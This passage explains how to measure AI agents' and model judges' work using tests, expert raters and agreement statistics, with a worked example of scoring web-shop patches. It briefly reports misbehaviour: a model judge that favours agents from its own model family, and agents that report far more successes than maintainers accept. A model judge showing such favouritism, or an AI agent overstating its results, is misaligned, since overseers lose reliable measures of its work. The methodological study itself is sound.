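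The matching rule also lacks a human baseline like METR's. Two doctors whose scores are always within a point of each other can still differ by more than 0.2 points on average, so one doctor might not have matched the others on all 11 criteria either. Without that baseline, the result of four out of 11 shows that the judges differed from these doctors' agreed view, but not that they were worse than another doctor would have been.

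### Clinical summaries

Model judges have done much better on some medical work. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* compared them with human evaluators on summaries of patients' records, using a scoring instrument already validated for human evaluators. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human scores (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854). This statistic measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the summaries rather than between the raters, and a perfect result is 1. The median difference between the model's score and the human score was zero, and the model took 22 seconds per evaluation.

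A likely reason for the better result is that a judge can compare a summary with the record it summarises. The judges in Rwanda had no such source for local practice. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a report on a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues, reports that more elaborate judging did not help with summaries either: several agents working together did no better than the best single judge.

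### When a model may replace a human rater

Even a correlation of 0.818 doesn't settle whether a hospital could use the model in place of one of its raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for that decision and recommends using at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The rule also provides the human baseline that the Rwandan comparison lacked.

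Suppose three maintainers and a model each mark the same 100 of the web shop's patches as pass or fail. The company compares one maintainer with the model by checking, for each patch, which of them agrees with more of the other two maintainers. They tie on 70 patches, the model does better on 12, and she does better on 18. Counting ties, the model does at least as well as she does on 82% of the patches, and she does at least as well as the model on 88%.

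The model is six points behind but far cheaper. Calderon and colleagues allow for the lower cost with a margin, which they suggest setting at 20 points if the human raters are experts, 15 if skilled workers and 10 if crowdworkers. The model wins the comparison if a significance test shows that its shortfall is smaller than the margin. With the figures above, it would win with a margin of 20 points and lose with a margin of 10.

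The company repeats the comparison, setting aside each of the other maintainers in turn, and corrects for running three tests. The model may replace a human rater if it wins against at least half of the maintainers, which here means two of the three.

Because the test allows a margin, a model that passes may be somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The suggested margins are largest where those people are experts, which makes sense if the main aim is to save the experts' time. If a wrong verdict could let customers pay twice, the company should choose a smaller margin before it sees the results. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the researcher can justify, and they name the consequences of mistakes as one consideration.

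They applied the rule to ten sets of human ratings and six models from 2024. On nine sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had earlier seemed to match human experts. Results also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on features of colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

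### What the rule assumes about the humans

The rule treats the human raters' shared view as the best available substitute for the truth. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proves that, for questions with fixed answers, the ideal judge always gives the majority verdict. The rule will therefore mark down a model for correctly spotting a leak of card numbers that two of the three maintainers missed.

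It also assumes that the raters are competent. Careless raters are easier to beat, so someone who wanted a model to pass could recruit them. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this possible misuse and ask researchers to describe their raters and report how well the raters agree.

Finally, each rater has to score enough items to be compared separately. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 raters judged only ten pairs each, so the tests of individual raters were too weak to be informative.

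*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this last requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures agreement before and after. The model passes if the swap doesn't increase disagreement by more than a tenth, after allowing for chance. Since the method doesn't use the raters' identities, different people can rate different items.

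Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of ratings for text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) passed. The share rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt for each dataset. All the text models passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on judgements of persuasiveness, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

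One dataset, made up of small photographs with recorded labels, allowed a check against known answers. Individual people label these photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify a model that equals or beats a typical human rater, although naming the object in a photograph is much simpler than judging medical advice.

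Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human raters, and both can hide a failure that affects only some raters. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but three of them failed among the Latinx raters. A pass also means little when the raters barely agree, because replacing one noisy rating with another changes nothing. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

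Neither test would suit the Rwandan scores well, because only two doctors scored each answer. Omar and colleagues' test needs at least three ratings per item, and Calderon and colleagues consider theirs less reliable with two raters. The doctors' discussions would also be a problem, because the agreed scores no longer show how much doctors scoring independently would differ.

### Whether it works and whether it is acceptable

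These comparisons suggest that the three methods suit different purposes. Tests are best at establishing whether something works, and they apply the same standard to every patch. Experts are best at deciding whether work is acceptable, which can depend on a project's conventions or on conditions in a Rwandan village. Model judges' assessments come closest to people's when the criterion is specific and the judges are given the material they need.

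Expert reading can correct a test even on whether code works. METR's maintainers found patches that had passed the tests but did not solve the problem. Experts also miss functional faults, particularly when they have no time to redo the work, as may have happened in GDPval. A second kind of evidence is most useful when it measures something the first misses, and less useful when both measure the same thing badly.

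Some people would object that this gives tests too much credit, because a test is only a proxy for human acceptance. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and programmers write tests to anticipate what maintainers will want. If a test rejects a patch that everyone considers good, the maintainers change the test. METR leans towards this view when it calls maintainer review the real-world standard and compares it to a market test.

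People's purposes determine what counts as good work. No test suite could establish that a shop should charge customers only once for each purchase. For tasks such as writing a letter to a client, the client's reaction is most of what matters.

But a reviewer's verdict is a proxy too. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so a single decision can't be the target. The web shop needs to charge customers only once and to have code that programmers can still change in two years. A maintainer predicts both from reading the patch. If she accepts it and customers are still charged twice, the payment records show that she was wrong.

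Maintainers' standards for accepting code can also change while the code stays the same. METR expects that maintainers may judge patches differently as agents write and review more of the code, and suggests that documentation and tidy formatting might matter less to AI programmers than to human ones. A score based on acceptance could then rise without the patches improving. Williams and colleagues raise a similar doubt about medicine, where a model judge that disagrees with clinicians may sometimes be closer to the truth.

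A good patch for the web shop therefore has to meet two requirements, and neither score can replace the other. A manager who read the 58% in METR's raw figures as the share of patches ready to merge would have expected more than twice as many as the maintainers accepted.

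## How to report disagreement between judges

Suppose four maintainers score two of the web shop's patches from 1 to 5. The first patch gets 3 from all four, and the second gets 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both average 3, but everyone finds the first patch mediocre, while half of the maintainers consider the second unusable. The shop should find out why before installing it. A majority vote also hides disagreement, because it treats a patch that three of five maintainers accept the same as one that all five accept.

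A single score also hides how much one judge varies. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 model judges rate each answer ten times. About a fifth of the ratings, and often more, differed from the score that the same judge gave that answer most often.

### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One maintainer overlooks that the patch leaves the phone app unchanged | Correct the verdict |
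| An ambiguous criterion | Customers must be able to retry "immediately" after a declined payment, and the patch makes them wait five seconds | Reword the rubric and rescore every patch |
| Missing expertise | Only one maintainer knows what the database does with two payments at the same instant | Ask another specialist or run a test |
| A difference in values | The patch blocks any identical order within a minute, which prevents double charges but also stops customers who want two | Report the split |

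The first three have an answer that the raters would probably accept once they saw it, so the evaluator should resolve them, but a difference in values has no such answer. If two maintainers accept the last patch and two refuse it, a score of 50% matches nobody's view. The company should publish the split with the reasons on each side, and its management should choose between lost sales and double charges. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, makes a similar argument in Hindustan Times about a customer-service bot that could offer a refund at once or first try to fix the fault. She says this choice is a business decision, and that leaving it to a majority of hired annotators would be an abdication.

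A majority vote corrects most slips, but it works badly when some judges lack the relevant expertise. If only one of three maintainers understands the database and sees that the patch fails, the other two can outvote her.

To tell the sources of disagreement apart, the company can ask raters to write down their reasons before they see anyone else's verdict. It can also give some patches to the same rater again a few weeks later. Most slips will disappear on the second reading, but a difference in values will persist even when the raters agree on the facts and on what the criterion means. Raters may also disagree because the patches are equally good. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, notes that low agreement can indicate either a poorly defined task or outputs that don't reliably differ.

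### Items with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes a rater considers two ratings defensible. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on who is speaking to whom, but if the form allows only "yes" or "no", the rater has to pick one. The data then show a firm opinion that the rater doesn't hold. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) separates this effect of forced choice from slips and from real differences in interpretation.

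Forced choice can make the wrong model judge look best. In an invented example, 70 of 100 comments are clear, and on the other 30 everyone considers both answers defensible but people tend to choose "toxic". Judge X gets all 70 clear comments right and chooses "not toxic" for the other 30, so it agrees with people on 70%. Judge Y gets 15 clear comments wrong but chooses "toxic" for the other 30, so it agrees with people on 85%. An evaluator who selects the judge with the higher agreement will choose Y, although X made no mistakes.

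Guerdan and colleagues found a real case of this when they had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge they chose using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for multiple defensible ratings.

One recommendation is to ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. An extra option such as "maybe" can serve the same purpose if the instructions state when to use it. The evaluator still has to decide how many raters must call a comment toxic for it to count as toxic. In this experiment, the dataset's creators set the threshold at half. A service for children might reasonably set it lower, so the report should state the threshold used.

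### Why raw agreement and kappa can differ

Two maintainers can agree on 90 out of 100 patches and still have very different values of Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The value depends on how many patches they pass:

| | Each passes half | Each passes nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
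| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. In the right-hand column, the two maintainers each fail ten patches but agree on only five of them. That would matter to the company if it relied on maintainers to catch bad patches. Raw agreement instead shows how often a second maintainer would have returned a different verdict, which is one patch in ten in both columns.

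A report should therefore give both figures, preferably with the counts behind them. A reader who sees only "90% agreement" can't tell which column applies, and one who sees only "kappa 0.44" may conclude that the maintainers disagree often. Kappa is also less certain in the right-hand column because so few patches fail. Its 95% confidence interval there runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.73, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 in the left-hand column.

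Percent agreement also depends on the number of possible answers, because people who guess agree less often when they have more options. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, had people answer questions about research papers. Agreement with the lead researchers was 81% on yes-or-no questions and 69% on multiple-choice questions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.52.

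### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its basic form requires two raters who have both scored everything. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic behind the clinicians' agreement on VERA-MH, allows for more raters and for gaps in the scores:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose three maintainers score six patches, but not all of them score every patch:

| Patch | First | Second | Third |
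|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | – |
| 3 | pass | fail | pass |
| 4 | fail | fail | – |
| 5 | – | fail | – |
| 6 | fail | – | fail |

Patch 5 drops out because it has only one score. The other five patches have 12 scores in total. Only patch 3 has any disagreement: two of its three possible pairs of scores differ. It has three of the 12 scores, so the observed disagreement is 3/12 × 2/3 = 0.167.

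The chance level is the probability that two scores drawn at random from the 12 will differ. Seven are passes and five are fails, so this probability is 2 × 7/12 × 5/11 = 0.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167/0.53 = 0.69.

For scores on a scale, alpha can count large differences more heavily than small ones. A common version squares the difference, so scores of 4 and 5 give a disagreement of 1, while scores of 1 and 5 give 16. The report should state which version it uses. Alpha depends on the pass rate much as kappa does, so it doesn't replace raw agreement either.

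### Correcting for a judge's errors

Agreement figures don't show how far a judge's errors have shifted a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction as for faulty tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Their version uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good work that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad work that it fails:

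true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 66% of an agent's patches. The true pass rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%.

A judge may be more lenient towards an agent from its own model family. If its specificity for that agent is 0.60, the same 66% score corresponds to 0.26 / 0.50 = 52%. Two agents with identical scores from this judge could actually differ by eight points.

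The judge in the first case overrates every agent whose true rate is below 75% and underrates every agent above it, so agents look more alike than they are. True rates of 50% and 60% would appear as 60% and 66%, and a ten-point lead would shrink to six points.

To estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to score some of the same work as the judge, and a small sample adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 patches, and both the judge and maintainers score another 200 chosen at random. The maintainers accept 120 of the 200. The judge passes 108 of those 120 and 24 of the 80 they reject, which gives the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70 above.

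| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score on 1,000 patches | 66% | 63% to 69% |
| Judge's score after correction | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Maintainers' scores on 200 patches alone | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 54% to 66% |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the true rate because it accounts only for random variation in which patches the judge scored, not for the judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true rates and found that such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of those rates. Their corrected intervals, which also include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, contained it about 95% of the time.

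The correction has done worse here than using the maintainers' scores alone. Lee and colleagues derive a formula showing that a judge that recognises good and bad work equally well must be right more than about 85% of the time before its corrected score can be more precise than the human scores used to correct it. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

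*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of a weak judge. It starts from the human scores and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = human rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on the other work − judge's rate on the sample)

In the example, the judge passes 66% of both sets, so no adjustment is needed. If it had passed 70% of the sample, the sampled patches would probably have been slightly easier than the rest. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate would fall to 60% + 0.5 × (66% − 70%) = 58%. The method uses the weight that minimizes the uncertainty, so a judge that can't distinguish good work from bad gets a weight near zero and has little effect on the estimate.

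The human-scored sample has to come from the same kind of work as the rest. If the company reused a sample from last year, when the agent produced more bad patches, prediction-powered inference would give a biased estimate. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction stays accurate in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

Those rates often change from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with an answer key, using Mistral Large as the judge.

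| | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and sharing one correction between the models made the error much worse. The correction divides the raw difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), so a small J enlarges any error in that difference. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overestimated the lead, and its interval missed the true value.

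Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, with an interval, and the difference between models. A low J or a large difference is a reason to weaken the claim. But a high J and a small difference don't guarantee a correct result. On mathematics questions, the same two models were almost level and had similar J, yet a shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

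### How many people should score each item

Evaluators with a fixed budget must choose between more items and more raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted the simulation to five sets of human ratings and created two artificial models, one that answered as people do and one with added noise. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show the first model to be better.

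| Ratings | If only the majority label counts | If the whole split of opinion counts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive comments, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

(These figures are for a model with 30% noise.)

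When an evaluator compares two models using only the majority label, adding raters can make the models harder to tell apart, because a majority vote over many answers also cancels out the noisier model's errors. If the evaluator instead compares the whole split of opinion, a few ratings per item aren't enough to distinguish a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say the study shows that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. The table supports this only for the second purpose. At 140 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings also cover just seven comments, which could be enough to distinguish two models in the simulation but can hardly represent everything people write online. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their advice by collecting new ratings, and that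 other kinds of noise might change the results.

Earlier studies appear to conflict on how many ratings to collect per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. The studies' different measures of success could explain much of the conflict.

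The simulation also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one strict rater may score 20 comments, and all 20 ratings then reflect that person's strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling raters from real data, keeping each person's ratings together. For the toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on some measures, including accuracy, and to 1,000 on others. Evaluators should publish an anonymous code for each rater with the scores, because this calculation requires knowing which ratings came from the same person.

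For the web shop, a sensible compromise is to have two maintainers score as many patches as the budget allows and everyone score a small subset to show how much they disagree.

### Choosing an adjudication rule beforehand

An *adjudication rule* determines the final verdict when raters disagree. Different rules can turn the same scores into different results. Suppose a patch leaks card numbers, and each of three maintainers has a 60% chance of noticing. Each also has a 5% chance of suspecting a leak in a safe patch. If they err independently:

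| Rule | Leaks caught | Safe patches refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if at least two see a leak | 65% | 0.7% |
| Refuse if anyone sees a leak | 94% | 14% |

Neither rule suits every criterion. The company could treat a single warning about a leak as a reason to run a test, which would catch most leaks without refusing many safe patches. A majority is probably enough for judging style.

The company should set the adjudication rule at the same time as the rubric, before scoring. The rule should specify who adjudicates, which patches they see and what happens if they can't decide. The adjudicator should not know which agent wrote the patch or how the first raters voted. Adjudicating only the disagreements misses mistakes that the raters share, so it helps to include some patches on which they agreed.

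Evaluators should keep the original scores and publish the results from both before and after adjudication. If several rules are equally reasonable, evaluators can publish the result under each one, as METR did with its three time horizons for one model.

### What published evaluations leave out

Mei and colleagues examined how researchers report disagreement between human raters. They started with 9,172 papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025, sampled studies in which people had judged long machine-written texts, and read 284 from 2024 and 2025 in full. Only 46% of the papers reported how far the raters agreed, and about 30% explained how they resolved disagreements. Of the papers that gave this explanation, 38% used a majority vote, 24% an average and 17% a discussion to reach consensus.

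Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none had calculated beforehand how many items they needed. The median paper gave seven of 20 details that would help someone repeat the study, even though any mention counted. Not every study needs an agreement figure, since some had one rater and others settled every item by discussion, but only 51% of the papers with more than one rater reported agreement.

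Reporting may have improved, but the evidence is rough because the reviews cover different kinds of papers. The 2020 survey mentions an earlier review in which 18% of 135 papers reported agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found that 12 of 44 papers on summaries of long texts did so (27%). Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in papers that used human ratings to check a model judge. In those papers, errors in the human ratings also distort the judge's measured accuracy.

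They offer a sample paragraph to show that a good description can be short. In it, they report that their own readers agreed on 73% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. The two passages may refer to different rounds of checking, but the text doesn't make this clear, which is a good reason to publish the underlying scores.

Inconsistent reporting also makes it hard to compare results from different organisations. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a tool that combines published scores with information about the model, the benchmark and the test settings. For example, the tool shows that a score of 0.994 reported for GPT-5 on "MATH" is one organisation's accuracy figure for the advanced section of a 500-problem version.

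Each card shows whether a result can be reproduced, how fully it is documented, who reported it and whether it is comparable with other results. In an audit of about 102,000 results, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The cards can show that two published scores conflict, but explaining why usually requires the individual verdicts, which the evaluator has to release.

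### A model report for the web shop

Suppose the company gives agents A and B the same 200 bugs, and blinded maintainers score both agents' patches for a random 100 of them. An invented report could begin with every kind of evidence in its own row:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 62% (55 to 68) | 58% (51 to 65) |
| Patches that maintainers accept | 41% (32 to 51) | 49% (39 to 59) |
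| Patches that judge 1 passes (same model family as A) | 61% | 59% |
| Patches that judge 2 passes | 52% | 58% |
| Patches that judge 3 passes | 50% | 57% |
| Patches that the agent itself reports as successful | 94% | 75% |

The brackets show 95% intervals. The judges' scores are raw and cover all 200 bugs. Averaging the six rows would give 60% for A and 59% for B, which would suggest the agents hardly differ on anything.

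The text below the table could read:

> Two maintainers independently scored each of the 200 sampled patches, using version 1 of the rubric. They agreed on 160 (80%, interval 74% to 85%), and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 (0.48 to 0.71). Under a rule that the company published before scoring, a third maintainer decided the other 40 without seeing the earlier verdicts or the agent's name. She accepted 20, refused 14 and left six unresolved, which count as refusals. She attributed 17 of the disagreements to slips, 12 to unclear wording, five to missing expertise and six to a difference in values. Those last six are the unresolved patches, which all block identical orders within a minute, and management has not yet decided whether the shop wants that. The acceptance rates were 43% for A and 47% for B when averaged over the first two verdicts, and 41% and 49% after adjudication. They would be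 43% and 53% if the unresolved patches counted as accepted. The ranking depends on which evidence is used. A leads by four points on the tests (interval −3 to 11), and B leads by eight among the maintainers (−3 to 19). Judge 1 ranks A first, while judges 2 and 3 rank B first. Judge 1 passed 24 of the 59 patches by A that the maintainers did not accept, and 15 of the 51 by B.

Adjudication doubled B's lead, which readers could not have known from the final figures. The intervals for both leads include zero, so the company can't claim that either agent is better, even on one kind of evidence. Judge 1's false-pass rates were 41% for A and 29% for B. A judge that favours its own family would be expected to produce such a difference, but with so few patches it could also be chance. A buyer who saw only judge 1's scores would have ranked A first.

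The company could strengthen the report by mixing in merged human patches, as METR did, to show how strict its maintainers are. It should also release the individual verdicts with coded names for the raters, so that readers can apply another adjudication rule and see whether the order changes.
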